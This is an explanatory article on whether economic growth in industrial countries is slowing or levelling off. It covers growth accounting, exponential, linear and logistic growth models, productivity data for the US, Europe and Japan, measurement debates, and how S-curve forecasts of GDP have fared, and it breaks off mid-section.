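# Does economic growth in industrial countries level off? How the decline in growth rates has been measured, modelled and explained

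## What does it mean for growth to slow or to reach a ceiling?

Economic growth is the increase in the amount of goods and services a country produces. In the countries that industrialised early, such as Britain, the United States and Germany, it has raised average incomes many times over since the early nineteenth century. Incomes there are still rising, but by a smaller percentage each year than in the decades after the Second World War. Economists disagree about where this decline leads. Growth might continue at a modest but steady rate, the rate might keep falling, or income itself might level off. These outcomes differ greatly in the long run but are hard to tell apart in the meantime.

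### Levels, increments and rates

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of a country's yearly output. GDP per capita is GDP divided by the population, and is the usual measure of average income. Economists normally adjust it for inflation, so that a rise means more goods and services, not just higher prices.

The annual increment is the amount by which GDP per capita changes in a year, and the growth rate is that amount as a percentage of the starting level. If GDP per capita goes from $50,000 to $51,000, the increment is $1,000 and the growth rate is 2%. Once GDP per capita has reached $100,000, another $1,000 is growth of only 1%. The growth rate can therefore halve while the increment stays the same. The increment can even rise while the growth rate falls, since 1.5% growth from $80,000 adds $1,200.

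GDP per capita equals output per hour worked (labour productivity) multiplied by hours worked per inhabitant. Growth in GDP per capita can therefore slow because output per hour is rising more slowly, or because a larger share of the population is retired, studying or out of work.

Labour productivity rises partly because workers get more machines, buildings and software to work with. Growth accounting, a method that the American economist Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, separates this effect from the rest. It starts from a formula that links output to inputs, most often the Cobb-Douglas production function:

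Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, which economists often put at about 0.3. A is total factor productivity (TFP), which covers whatever lets the same capital and labour produce more. When quantities multiply, their small percentage changes add up, so the formula becomes a statement about growth rates:

output growth = TFP growth + capital share × capital growth + labour share × labour growth

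Statisticians can measure output, capital and labour. They cannot observe TFP, so they calculate it as what remains.

In the United States in 2025, output in private business outside farming grew 2.6%, capital input 2.7% and labour input 1.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). The published numbers imply a capital share of roughly 0.4, so capital contributed about 1.1 percentage points of growth (0.4 × 2.7) and labour about 0.7 (0.6 × 1.1), which leaves 0.8 for TFP. Hours worked rose 0.4%, so labour productivity grew 2.2%. The rest of the increase in labour input came from changes in the age, education and sex of the workforce, which the Bureau accounts for by weighting hours by pay.

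TFP is a residual, so it includes more than technology. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists efficiency improvements, returns to scale and the movement of resources between uses alongside technological change. Some other TFP series count only hours as labour, so they also include the gains from better schooling. TFP growth varies from year to year. It was 1.5% in 2024, almost double the 2025 rate, but a gap like that between two years is not enough to establish a trend.

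### Three meanings of "saturation"

Someone who writes that growth is saturating may have any of three claims in mind.

In the mildest case, growth settles at a lower steady rate, say 1% a year instead of 2%. Income then doubles every 70 years instead of every 35, but it still rises by a larger amount each year.

A stronger claim is that the growth rate falls towards zero while income rises without limit. For example, if an economy adds $1,000 per person every year, income per person will eventually pass any given level, but the growth rate will keep falling because $1,000 is an ever smaller fraction of the total.

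The strongest claim is that income approaches a ceiling, a finite level that it never passes. The increments must then shrink too, and fast enough that the sum of all future increments is finite. A ceiling therefore implies that the growth rate tends to zero, but the growth rate can also tend to zero while income keeps rising without limit.

Professional economists also treat the last two as the same. In *When economic growth is less than exponential*, Groth, Koch and Steger (2009) quote Alwyn Young, who wrote in 1998 that if past discoveries do too little to help new ones for growth to stay constant, "the development of the economy grinds to a halt". They then work through a model of this kind, in which research produces growth and the population is constant. If a planner discounts the future at any constant positive rate, all labour eventually moves out of research and consumption per head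 stops rising, much as Young wrote. If the planner values future generations as much as present ones, income can rise for ever at a falling percentage rate.

### Three curves

Each way of growing has a simple formula, in which y is income, y₀ is starting income and t is the number of years.

Exponential growth is growth at a constant rate g:

y = y₀ × (1 + g)^t

Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal percentage changes. Most growth theory assumes this form, which *Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?* (Lange, Pütz and Kopp, 2016) attributes to the way economists build their models. Roy Harrod's 1939 model, among the first modern ones, centres on the rate of growth, "the increment being expressed as a fraction of its existing level". In his model, people save a fixed fraction of income, say 10%, and each extra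 unit of yearly output requires a fixed amount of capital, say five units. An income of 100 then yields savings of 10, which raise output by 2. The next year's income of 102 yields savings of 10.2, which raise output by 2.04. The growth rate stays at 2% because the two ratios stay fixed.

Solow's 1956 model drops the assumption that capital is always equally productive. Each addition to capital per worker raises output by less than the one before, so accumulation alone cannot keep income per worker rising. In the long run, income per worker grows at the rate of technological progress, which the model takes as given. Long-run growth is therefore exponential only because the modeller assumes that this rate is constant. Nicholas Kaldor provided evidence for this assumption in 1961, when he listed a roughly constant growth rate of output per worker among the main regularities of long-run growth.

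Linear growth, also called additive or arithmetic growth, is growth by a constant increment b:

y = y₀ + b × t

If GDP per capita, y, rises by a constant amount b each year, its growth rate is b/y, which falls as y rises. Kitov and Kitov use this model for the long-term growth trend in the largest rich economies in *Real GDP per capita since 1870*.

The logistic curve comes from the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst, who introduced it in 1838 to describe populations that run up against limited resources. With a ceiling M, it is:

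y = M / (1 + (M/y₀ − 1) × e^(−rt))

In logistic growth, output y grows at the rate r(1 − y/M), where M is the ceiling. Far below the ceiling, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential at rate r. At half the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen to half of r and the absolute increments are at their largest. After that, the increments shrink along with the growth rate.

Suppose income starts at 100 and initially grows at 2% a year. The linear path then adds 2 every year. Suppose the logistic path has a ceiling of 400. Income starts at a quarter of that ceiling, so r must be about 2.67% for growth to start at 2%.

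| Path | Income after 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years | Growth rate after 100 years | Increment after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 269 | 724 | 5,248 | 2% | 14.5 |
| Linear | 200 | 300 | 500 | 0.67% | 2.0 |
| Logistic, ceiling 400 | 223 | 331 | 394 | 0.46% | 1.5 |

The exponential path soon rises well above the others, which matters for long-term planning. Lange and colleagues point out that governments usually base the financing of pensions and other social security on exponential projections, which become unreliable if growth is linear.

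The linear and logistic paths stay within 14% of each other for about 135 years, and throughout that time the logistic path, which has a ceiling, is the higher of the two. An observer who did not know the true increment and drew the best straight line would find the difference even harder to see. A line that starts at 100 and rises by 2.4 a year stays within 2.5% of the logistic path for more than ninety years, and a bad recession can move income by more than that.

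Early data also give little information about how high a ceiling might be, which is a problem for anyone fitting an S-shaped curve to a national economy. If the ceiling were 800 instead of 400 and growth still started at 2%, income after 25 years would be about 162 instead of 157.

Exponential and linear growth are easier to separate. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, give a rough calculation for TFP. If both paths start with growth of 2% a year and random noise moves the measured level by about 1%, the gap between the paths reaches twice the size of the noise after some 10 to 12 years. This is a favourable case because it assumes that the initial trend is known exactly. Researchers have to estimate the trend from the same noisy data, and both curves can fit well within the period used for the estimate. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, therefore argues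 that the proper test is to fit each curve to one period and see how well it forecasts a later one.

### Between the curves

The three formulas do not exhaust the possibilities. Groth and colleagues describe a whole family of paths that runs from exponential growth to no growth at all. With g₀ as the growth rate at the start, the family is:

y = y₀ × (1 + β × g₀ × t)^(1/β)

The damping coefficient β sets how fast the growth rate declines. As β approaches zero, income growth becomes exponential. At β = 1 it is linear, and as β goes to infinity, income stays at its starting level. When β is between 0 and 1, income rises by larger amounts over time, though its growth rate falls. When β is above 1, income rises by smaller amounts over time but still has no ceiling.

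Paths with β above 1 can be mistaken for paths with a ceiling. With β = 2 and the same starting point as before, income is about 173 after 50 years and 224 after 100, when it is growing by 0.4% a year. That is slower than the logistic path at the same date, and the yearly increment has dropped from 2 to 0.9. Yet income on this path will eventually pass 400 and any other level. A low growth rate and shrinking increments therefore cannot establish that a ceiling exists. That requires either a reason for the ceiling, such as a physical constraint, or data from very close to it.

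Productivity and income can follow different paths with β below 1. Philippon argues that TFP grows linearly, but this does not imply that income does too. Higher TFP makes investment more profitable, so firms install more capital per worker, which raises output further. In the long run of the standard model, labour productivity is proportional to TFP raised to the power 1/(1 − α), where α is capital's share of income. If α is 0.3, the exponent is about 1.43, and a 50% rise in TFP eventually raises output per hour by almost 80%.

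If TFP grows linearly and hours per person stay constant, income in the example rises from 100 to about 213 after 50 years and 349 after 100. This is the family's path with β = 0.7. By year 100, the growth rate has fallen to 0.83%, while the yearly increment has risen from 2 to 2.9. Philippon proves that, in general, the increments in labour productivity grow without bound while its growth rate converges to zero. Percentage growth rates in such an economy would show a slowdown, even though each generation would gain more in absolute terms than the one before.

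Groth and colleagues fitted their formula to GDP per capita in a sample of rich countries after the Second World War. The fit was remarkably good, and the damping coefficients were all positive, from 0.17 for the United Kingdom to 1.43 for Germany. But the fitted growth rate for Germany in 1951 was 12.4%, a rate characteristic of postwar rebuilding, and growth that starts so high might slow to a lower steady rate just as well as to zero. Groth and colleagues do not claim that damped growth describes the data better than a transition to exponential growth would.

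## How much has growth slowed in rich countries?

After 1973, growth in GDP per capita fell by more than half in Western Europe and Japan. It fell less in the United States, where the larger drop came after 2000. For the years before modern national accounts, most economists rely on the estimates of Angus Maddison, a British economic historian. The growth rates for 1870 to 1998 in the table below come from his book *The World Economy* (2001). The last column gives rounded figures from national accounts.

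| GDP per capita, % growth a year | 1870–1913 | 1950–1973 | 1973–1998 | 2007–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| United Kingdom | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Germany | 1.6 | 5.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| France | 1.5 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Japan | 1.5 | 8.1 | 2.3 | 0.5 |

None of these countries grew by as much as 2% a year before 1914. Germany, France and Japan grew exceptionally fast between 1950 and 1973 because they were rebuilding after the war and catching up with the United States. After 1973, German growth returned to its pre-1914 rate. But from 2007 to 2019, all five countries grew more slowly than before 1914.

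The decline in growth after 1973 looks larger in percentages than in absolute terms. Japan's growth rate fell by about 70%, but its annual increase in GDP per person fell only from about $410 to about $360, in Maddison's 1990 dollars. In the United States, the annual increase rose from about $310 to about $430.

The United States has the steadiest growth record. Its GDP per capita grew by an average of 1.9% a year from 1870 to 1998 and usually returned to its trend after a setback. Average income was barely higher in 1940 than in 1929, but by the early 1950s it was back near its pre-Depression path. If the 1.9% rate had continued after 2007, average income in 2019 would have been about 11% higher than it was. That shortfall is smaller than the one in the 1930s, so it does not by itself prove that the long-run rate has changed.

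### Productivity in the United States

American incomes slowed several years before American productivity did. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the following growth rates for private business outside farming:

| % growth a year | 1990–2000 | 2000–2007 | 2007–2019 | 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Hours worked | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Labour productivity | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
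| TFP | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Output growth fell after 2000, even though productivity was growing faster than before, because total hours worked hardly rose. Growth in GDP per capita also fell, from about 2.2% a year in the 1990s to about 1.5% a year from 2000 to 2007. The slowdown therefore began around 2000 when measured by GDP per capita, but in the middle of the decade when measured by labour productivity or total factor productivity (TFP).

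The productivity slowdown looks sharpest when the dividing line is the end of 2004. Boppart and Li (2021), in *Productivity slowdown*, compare 1996–2004 with 2005–2019. Labour productivity growth fell from 3.3% a year to 1.4%, and TFP growth from 1.8% to 0.45%. By their accounting, TFP explains 71% of the decline in labour productivity growth and slower growth in capital per worker explains 30%. The quality of the workforce improved slightly faster than before, which offset about 2% of the decline. (Because of rounding, the three figures do not add up to exactly 100%.)

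Even this division probably understates how much of the decline comes from TFP, because slower TFP growth also leads firms to install less capital. In the standard model, with a capital share of one third, a drop of 1.37 percentage points in TFP growth eventually lowers labour productivity growth by about 2.1 points, slightly more than the whole decline that Boppart and Li measured.

US productivity growth had slowed before. Output per hour in business rose by a little under 3% a year between 1947 and 1973, then by only about 1.5% a year until 1995. TFP growth fell from about 2% a year to about 0.5%. Growth revived between 1995 and 2004, when firms adopted computers and the internet on a large scale.

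### Productivity in Europe and Japan

Western Europe had no such revival in labour productivity. Fernald and Inklaar (2020), in *Does Disappointing European Productivity Growth Reflect a Slowing Trend?*, combine the fifteen countries that belonged to the European Union before 2004:

| EU-15, % growth a year | 1985–1995 | 1995–2007 | 2007–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
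| TFP | 0.95 | 0.47 | −0.12 |

European TFP growth has been falling since the 1960s. Fernald and Inklaar regard much of the early decline as benign, because it reflected the end of the boost from catching up with the United States. They do not regard the decline since the 1990s as benign, because Europe stopped catching up while its productivity was still below the American level.

The average for the fifteen countries hides large differences. Fernald, Inklaar and Ruzic (2023), in *The Productivity Slowdown in Advanced Economies*, look at countries separately and leave out government, education, health and real estate, where output is hard to measure. In Germany and France, labour productivity slowed after 1995 but TFP growth picked up, much as it did in the United States. Smaller contributions from capital in Germany and from workforce skills in France more than offset the gain. In Italy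 and Spain, TFP fell almost continuously, from 85% of the American level in 1995 to 70% in 2018. One explanation is that cheap credit after the introduction of the euro flowed to unproductive firms.

After 2007, TFP growth also dropped sharply in Germany, France and the United Kingdom, and turned negative in the last two. In the same dataset, American TFP rose by 14% between 1995 and 2007, but by only 2% over the next twelve years. The official series for private business shows a milder slowdown, with growth of 0.6% a year, or about 7% in total, between 2007 and 2019.

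Boppart and Li describe very fast growth in Japan after the war, followed by labour productivity growth of around 2% a year, with some large swings. Since the early 2000s, growth has been below that rate in Japan, Germany, France and the United States. Their charts average each year with the four before it, so changes in growth show up late. This may be one reason they date the European slowdown later than Fernald and colleagues do.

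### How the starting year changes the verdict

American labour productivity grew by 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. That was less than half the rate during the revival of 1996–2004, and 0.8 percentage points below the 1947–2007 average of about 2.3%. But it was no lower than the rate in 1973–1995.

A chart that begins in 1995 shows a boom followed by a slump, while one that begins in 1947 shows alternating fast and slow periods. The longer chart does not fit well with a steady approach to a ceiling. On a logistic or linear path, the growth rate should keep gradually falling, but it revived for nine years after two slow decades. The revival does not rule out such a path, since an unusual technology could interrupt a long decline.

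The European figures look much more like a continuous decline, at least from the 1960s on. But 1960 was near the peak of the postwar catch-up, and figures starting in 1870 would show growth accelerating over the next ninety years.

### Growth since the pandemic

The pandemic made productivity figures hard to interpret for several years. In 2020, American firms laid off mainly younger and less educated workers, so the average skill of those still working jumped. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that this change in composition raised labour input per hour by 2.8% that year, and that labour input per hour fell by 0.8% in 2021. Output per hour then dropped by 1.5% in 2022, according to the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (March 2026).

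Fernald and colleagues concluded that by mid-2022 productivity in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom was roughly back on its slow earlier trend. They repeated this conclusion in the 2025 journal version of their paper but added that it was early to tell.

Productivity growth in the United States has picked up since 2022. Output per hour rose by 2.0% in 2023, 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 2.1% higher than a year before, according to the November issue of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Growth since the end of 2019 has averaged 2.2% a year, the same as the average since 1947. TFP growth has recovered less fully. It averaged 1.0% a year in 2019–2025, up from 0.6% in the previous twelve years but below the 1.3% of 2000–2007.

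America's recent productivity growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that growth was already falling towards zero, but it may not mean the slowdown is over. The recent rate covers less than seven years, including a pandemic, and the revival that began in 1995 lasted only about nine. The pace also changes quickly. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour in the first quarter of 2026 was 2.9% higher than a year earlier, and notes that the adoption of AI was still limited.

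British productivity has improved too. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles (2026), in *Q3 2026*, report that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.5% higher than a year earlier and 8.8% higher than in 2019. The rise since 2019 works out at about 1.2% a year. But in the same quarter GDP did not grow in Italy or Japan, and it shrank in France. A single quarter is weak evidence of a trend, but there is no sign yet of a revival across all the rich countries.

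### The 2008 crisis or a slowing trend?

The financial crisis of 2008 hit all the large rich economies at about the same time, and productivity growth was low in all of them afterwards. The crisis is a plausible cause. Banks cut their lending, and firms may have responded by spending less on research and other innovation, which would have held productivity down for years.

Fernald and colleagues compare this account with another, in which the trend itself had already slowed. Computers and the internet gave productivity an exceptional boost from the mid-1990s, as firms reorganised their work around them, but the boost had ended by the mid-2000s. Because the United States had the highest overall productivity, its slowdown meant that the technological frontier was advancing more slowly. Other countries close to the frontier draw on the same ideas, so their growth would slow too, perhaps after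 a few years.

The two accounts imply different dates for the start of the US slowdown. If the crisis caused it, productivity growth should have held up until the recession began at the end of 2007, but it slowed earlier. The level of TFP peaked in 2006, and Fernald and Inklaar found that TFP grew more slowly between the end of 2004 and the end of 2007 than between the end of 2007 and 2019, even though the later period includes the recession. Professional forecasters had also begun to lower their expectations before the crisis.

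Three years of weak growth would not normally establish a new trend, because TFP is so erratic. This episode is more persuasive because growth stayed low for another twelve years. If the crisis were the main cause, the weak years before it would have to be a coincidence.

The European dates are less informative because they fit two explanations. TFP in Germany, France and the United Kingdom peaked in 2007, shortly before the financial crisis, so the crisis may have caused the slowdown. The slowdown may also have started in the United States and reached Europe with a lag.

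To find out whether Europe was slowing before the crisis, Fernald and Inklaar estimated the trend in TFP growth with a moving average of about twelve years. The collapse of 2008 and 2009 pulls down such an average for earlier years, so they repeated the calculation with data that ended in 2007. The estimated trend still fell, from 0.9% a year in the early 1990s to 0.4% just before the recession.

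If a shortage of credit had been the main cause of the slowdown, firms should have ended up with unusually little capital for the amount they produced. Investment did fall sharply after 2007, but output and hours were weak too. Fernald and colleagues found that workforce skills and the ratio of capital to output together contributed at least as much to productivity growth after 2007 as in 1995–2007. They conclude that weak investment was mostly a symptom of slow growth.

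This test does not exclude every effect of the crisis. The crisis could have lowered TFP by reducing research, without making capital scarce, and statistical tests find some evidence of a further break after 2007 in parts of northern Europe, though the results depend on the dataset. Studies of earlier deep recessions and banking crises also reach different conclusions about whether such events do lasting harm to productivity, although the evidence of lasting harm to employment is stronger. Fernald and colleagues accept that the crisis may have mattered in some countries but consider the slower trend the main explanation.

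They describe the end of a temporary boost rather than a ceiling. Growth could then settle at a low rate, fall further or rise again with the next major technology.

### Could the slowdown be a measurement error?

National accounts value most goods and services at the prices people pay. A free search engine or online map therefore adds little to GDP beyond the advertising that pays for it, however useful it is. Statisticians must also decide how much of a price change reflects better quality. If they miss an improvement, they overstate inflation and understate output. The accounts treat much of firms' spending on training, design and organisation as a running cost, although it can raise output for years, as a machine does.

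Errors of this kind are certainly real, but they can explain a slowdown only if they have become larger. If statisticians had missed one percentage point of growth every year both before and after 2004, true labour productivity growth would have fallen from 4.3% to 2.4% instead of from 3.3% to 1.4%, and the slowdown would have been just as large.

If American labour productivity had continued to grow at 3.3% a year after 2004, output per hour in 2019 would have been a third higher than the official figure. For mismeasurement to explain this gap, the statistics would have to have missed more than $5 trillion of business output in 2019, or about $16,000 per person. The late 1990s are a high benchmark, though. Measured against the 1947–2007 average, the gap that opened between 2007 and 2019 is about 10%, or roughly $1.6 trillion.

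Chad Syverson made a similar calculation in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017) and arrived at $3 trillion or more of missing output by 2015. He compared this with published estimates of what internet services are worth to consumers beyond what they pay, and even the largest fell far short. He also found that productivity had slowed in dozens of countries, and that the size of the slowdown was unrelated to how much digital technology a country produced or used. If unmeasured digital benefits explained the slowdown, the most digital economies should show the largest apparent slowdown.

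Unmeasured improvements in computer quality do not explain the slowdown either. David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf corrected the official prices of computer equipment in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016). Their corrections added more to growth before 2004 than after, because the United States made more of this equipment in the earlier period, so the corrected slowdown in labour productivity was slightly larger than the official one.

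A different error arises when a new product replaces an old one. Statisticians often assume that the quality-adjusted price changed as it did for products that stayed on the market, which misses much of the improvement. In *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and colleagues estimated that this hides at least half a percentage point of American growth a year, an amount that rose only slightly after the mid-2000s. In a survey of the research on measurement, Boppart and Li conclude that measurement errors are unlikely to explain the recent slowdown in TFP.

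Intangible investment is harder to assess, because counting it adds to both output and capital. If a firm's spending on training is treated as investment, the added output raises measured TFP growth and the added capital lowers it. The net effect depends on which is growing faster.

Fernald and colleagues compared growth in total factor productivity with and without a broad range of intangibles for twelve countries between 1999 and 2017. Counting intangibles made no difference or slightly lowered measured growth in the United States and Spain, and modestly raised it in Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom. Because the comparison covers a single period, it cannot directly show how counting intangibles affects the change in growth from one period to another. It suggests, however, that the recent weakness in the large economies would remain under a broader definition of capital.

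In comparisons between countries, ordinary data revisions can matter more than these conceptual problems. The 2009 edition of EU KLEMS, a widely used database on productivity by industry, put TFP growth in 1995–2007 at 0.7% a year in Germany and 1.2% in the United States. The 2021 edition put it at 1.1% and 1.3%. This shrank the American lead by more than half, mainly because the newer edition showed much slower growth in German capital.

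Hours worked are also uncertain, which greatly affects estimates of recent growth. The British productivity gain of 8.8% since 2019 relies on a new method of estimating hours, which the UK's Office for National Statistics adopted as its standard in November 2026. The older household survey recorded more hours, which reduces the gain to 3.4%, as McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles show. For the same output, productivity growth since 2019 is therefore either about 1.2% or about 0.5% a year. In the United States, a revision of working hours helped raise the estimated growth rate since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% in March 2026. The two British methods diverge mainly after the pandemic, so the choice between them affects the apparent strength of the recent recovery much more than the evidence for a slowdown in the 2000s.

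## Do S-shaped curves fit industries and whole economies?

A long slowdown in growth looks like the upper half of an S-shaped curve, and several researchers have fitted such curves to national income to try to find its ceiling. The idea comes from studies of single industries, where the evidence for it is much better.

### How single industries grow

In *Secular movement in production and prices* (1930), the American economist Simon Kuznets fitted logistic and Gompertz curves to long records of the output of individual goods, such as coal and pig iron. Both curves are S-shaped and approach a ceiling. On a logistic curve the growth rate falls in proportion to the level already reached, while on a Gompertz curve it falls by the same fraction every year. Kuznets argued that an industry's growth slows because its big technical advances tend to come early, slower-growing industries connected with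 it hold it back, and competitors in younger countries take part of its market.

In *Retardation in the Growth of Industries* (1934), Arthur Burns examined 142 American production series, most of which ran from about 1870 to 1929. He wanted a curve that could show growth speeding up as well as slowing down, so he did not assume a ceiling on output. He fitted a parabola to the logarithm of output, which lets the growth rate rise or fall at a steady pace. For pig iron, the rate fell from 8.5% a year in 1875 to 7.2% in 1885 and 5.9% in 1895.

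In 122 of the 142 series, growth slowed by more than population growth did. The typical growth rate fell by about one percentage point per decade, though every industry had some periods of faster growth.

A few of Burns's series accelerated. Whaling did so only because its decline became less steep, but gasoline and rubber grew faster and faster as cars spread. Burns found older records for five other growing activities that seemed to be accelerating, including coastal shipping and cigarettes, and four of the five had slowed over the longer period. His series covered only about a third of manufacturing output and hardly any services, so the evidence for slowing growth is strongest for raw materials.

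Burns saw this slowing as a result of progress. New goods take customers from old ones and later lose them to still newer goods. Producers also learn to get more out of their materials. American power stations cut their coal use from 6.4 pounds per kilowatt-hour in 1902 to 1.68 pounds in 1929, which held back coal mining while electricity boomed. Between 1918 and 1930, cars and tractors replaced so many horses that farmers no longer needed some 25 million acres to feed them, and the production of oats and hay slowed. Growth also slows for an arithmetical reason, since a tiny industry can double its output far more easily than a large one.

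Each of Burns's fitted curves implies a date at which the industry will peak, but he warned against treating these dates as predictions. The curves for aluminium and steel had already peaked by 1930, but he thought the true peaks were probably far off. American steel output later more than doubled by 1973, and aluminium output rose about fortyfold by 1980. He was less cautious about railway passenger traffic, which he thought unlikely to surpass its earlier peak in the foreseeable future, but wartime traffic in 1944 was about twice that peak.

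### Why the total need not follow its parts

If every industry slows down, it may seem that the whole economy has to slow down too. It does not, because new industries can keep appearing. Suppose that one industry starts every 20 years, and that each produces 10% of its eventual output in its first 20-year period, 50% in its second, 90% in its third and 100% from then on. The first industry levels off at 100. The total then depends on how large the later industries are:

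| Total output in period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each new industry is half as large as the last | 10 | 55 | 118 | 159 | 179 | 190 | 195 |
| Each is as large as the last | 10 | 60 | 150 | 250 | 350 | 450 | 550 |
| Each is 1.5 times as large as the last | 10 | 65 | 188 | 381 | 672 | 1,108 | 1,762 |

When each new industry is smaller than the last, the total approaches a ceiling of 200. When they are all the same size, the total settles into linear growth of 100 per period. When each is larger than the last, the total approaches exponential growth of 50% per period, or about 2% a year. Every industry in the table follows the same S-curve, so the shape of the individual curves does not determine the shape of the total.

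Burns (1934), in *The Growth of Total Production*, pointed out that total growth can speed up even when every existing industry is slowing and no new ones appear. Suppose an old industry produces 90 and grows by 1% a year, while a young one produces 10 and grows by 10%. Together they grow by 1.9%. Over the next twenty years their growth rates fall gradually to 0.8% and 8%. By then the old industry produces about 108 and the young one about 56, and together they grow by 3.3%, because the faster-growing industry's share of output has risen from a tenth to about a third.

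Burns had only poor statistics for total output, but they illustrate the importance of new industries. The statistician Carl Snyder compiled two indexes covering the period after the Civil War. One followed a fixed list of 49 series and showed growth slowing slightly, while the other, with 87 series, added industries as they appeared and showed growth speeding up. Burns concluded that any slowdown in total production had probably been slight, and that growth might even have quickened. The following decades supported his conclusion, as American GDP per capita kept returning to its long-run trend even after steel, cotton goods and many other old industries stopped growing.

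Industries' shares of output have continued to change since Burns wrote. Metcalfe, Foster and Ramlogan (2003), in *Adaptive Economic Growth*, followed 459 American manufacturing industries from 1958 to 1996. The correlation between the industries' 1958 shares and their later ones weakened almost every year, whereas the shares would have stayed constant if all the industries had grown at the same rate. They argue that the growth rate of the whole economy is a statistical average that may not describe any single industry.

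The argument about sums removes one reason to expect a ceiling, but it does not guarantee growth. For growth to continue, new industries must keep arriving and must be big enough. In the first row of the table, new industries arrive at regular intervals forever, but total output still levels off.

### A ceiling on income per person

Some forecasters skip the industries and fit an S-curve directly to national income. Theodore Modis (2013), in *Long-term GDP forecasts and the prospects for growth*, treats GDP per capita like a species filling an ecological niche. Modis, a physicist who works as a forecasting consultant, uses this form of the logistic curve:

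X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))) + C

X is GDP per capita in year t, M is the height of the S-curve, α is its steepness and t₀ is its midpoint. C moves the whole curve up or down, which can make up for missing early data. The ceiling on income is therefore M + C. Modis fitted the curve to about eighty years of American data up to 2012, both real (inflation-adjusted) and nominal (unadjusted), and to nominal Japanese data. The last row below adds rounded figures based on official national accounts. Its figure for real income is the 2012 level in 2005 dollars, extended using official growth rates since then.

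| GDP per capita | US, real (2005 dollars) | US, nominal | Japan, nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height M | $85,000 | $63,400 | 3.95 million yen |
| Ceiling M + C | $83,400 | $63,800 | 4.01 million yen |
| Steepness α | 0.029 | 0.086 | 0.175 |
| Midpoint | late 2005 | mid-1998 | 1980 |
| Average error of the fit | 2.9% | 7.9% | 5.8% |
| Actual level in 2025 | about $54,000 | about $90,000 | above 5 million yen |

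In 2019 American nominal income passed the ceiling of the S-shaped curve that Modis had fitted to it, and it is now about 40% above that ceiling. The curve gives about $58,000 for 2025. It was already too low by 2017, when actual income was about $60,000 and the curve gave $54,000. Modis noted that the International Monetary Fund's forecasts for 2013–2017 rose above the range he expected to contain nominal income nine times out of ten. A change to the national accounts in 2013, which began to count research as investment, raised American GDP by about 3.5%, far too little to explain the gap.

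Modis also forecast that growth in American nominal income per person would fall to 1.1% a year by 2020 and 0.5% by 2030. Actual growth averaged about 3.4% a year between 2012 and 2019. It turned negative during the pandemic in 2020, jumped to more than 10% in 2021, and was above 4% in both 2024 and 2025. The forecast for 2030 could still come true only if nominal growth fell sharply within a few years.

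Japan seemed to be Modis's best case. Its nominal income per person had stayed near 4 million yen since the early 1990s, and he wrote that it had completed its logistic curve, with "no uncertainties around this logistic fit". He acknowledged that the rise in income forecast by the IMF would contradict the curve if it continued well beyond 2017. The rise did continue, and Japan's nominal income per person is now more than a quarter above the curve's ceiling.

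### Why a ceiling on money income is doubtful

Nominal income is real income multiplied by the price level, and the price level depends heavily on monetary policy. The Federal Reserve adopted an explicit inflation target of 2% in January 2012, and the Bank of Japan did the same a year later. At 2% inflation, nominal income doubles every 35 years even if real income doesn't grow. Competition for resources therefore couldn't hold nominal income below a fixed number of dollars unless prices also stopped rising.

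Japan's nominal income levelled off largely because the average price of its output fell in most years between the mid-1990s and 2013, while real income rose slowly. Once prices began to rise again, so did nominal income, although real growth remained weak.

Modis thought nominal income reflected more than policy. He argued that inflation "must also have some natural origin" because his curves for nominal and real income both describe natural growth. He divided the nominal curve by the real one to forecast prices. The ceilings of the two American curves imply that prices will eventually fall to about 77% of their 2005 level. Modis expected the consumer price index to begin a gentle decline shortly after 2012, but it rose by about 40% between 2012 and 2025.

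His curve for real income has been much more accurate. It puts GDP per capita in 2025 at about $53,000 in 2005 dollars, only 2 or 3% below the actual figure. But we can infer little about the ceiling from this, because income is still only about two thirds of the way to it. From 2007 to 2025 income rose by about $600 a year on average, almost exactly as much as on the curve, but a straight line with the same slope would have fit equally well.

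The starting year matters here too. From 2012, when income was still depressed by the recession, the average increase was about $850 a year, whereas the fitted curve rises by only about $620 a year at its steepest (α × M / 4). Recovery from the recession could explain the difference without contradicting the curve, but the data are also compatible with increments that are not shrinking.

### Ceilings for total GDP

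Arnab Ray (2022), in *Logistic forecasting of GDP competitiveness*, fitted logistic curves to the total GDP of six economies, using World Bank data in US dollars up to 2020. The curves level off at $30 trillion for the United States, $80 trillion for China, $5.2 trillion for Japan, $4.4 trillion for Germany, $3 trillion for the United Kingdom and $6 trillion for India. Ray considered the American fit the most convincing and the Chinese one inadequate, because Chinese GDP was on average about 36% below its curve.

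The American ceiling lasted three years after publication. Ray (2023), in *Logistic modelling of economic dynamics*, fitted the same curve again and gave a formula for the time it takes to reach the midpoint:

(1 / r) × ln(M / y₀ − 1)

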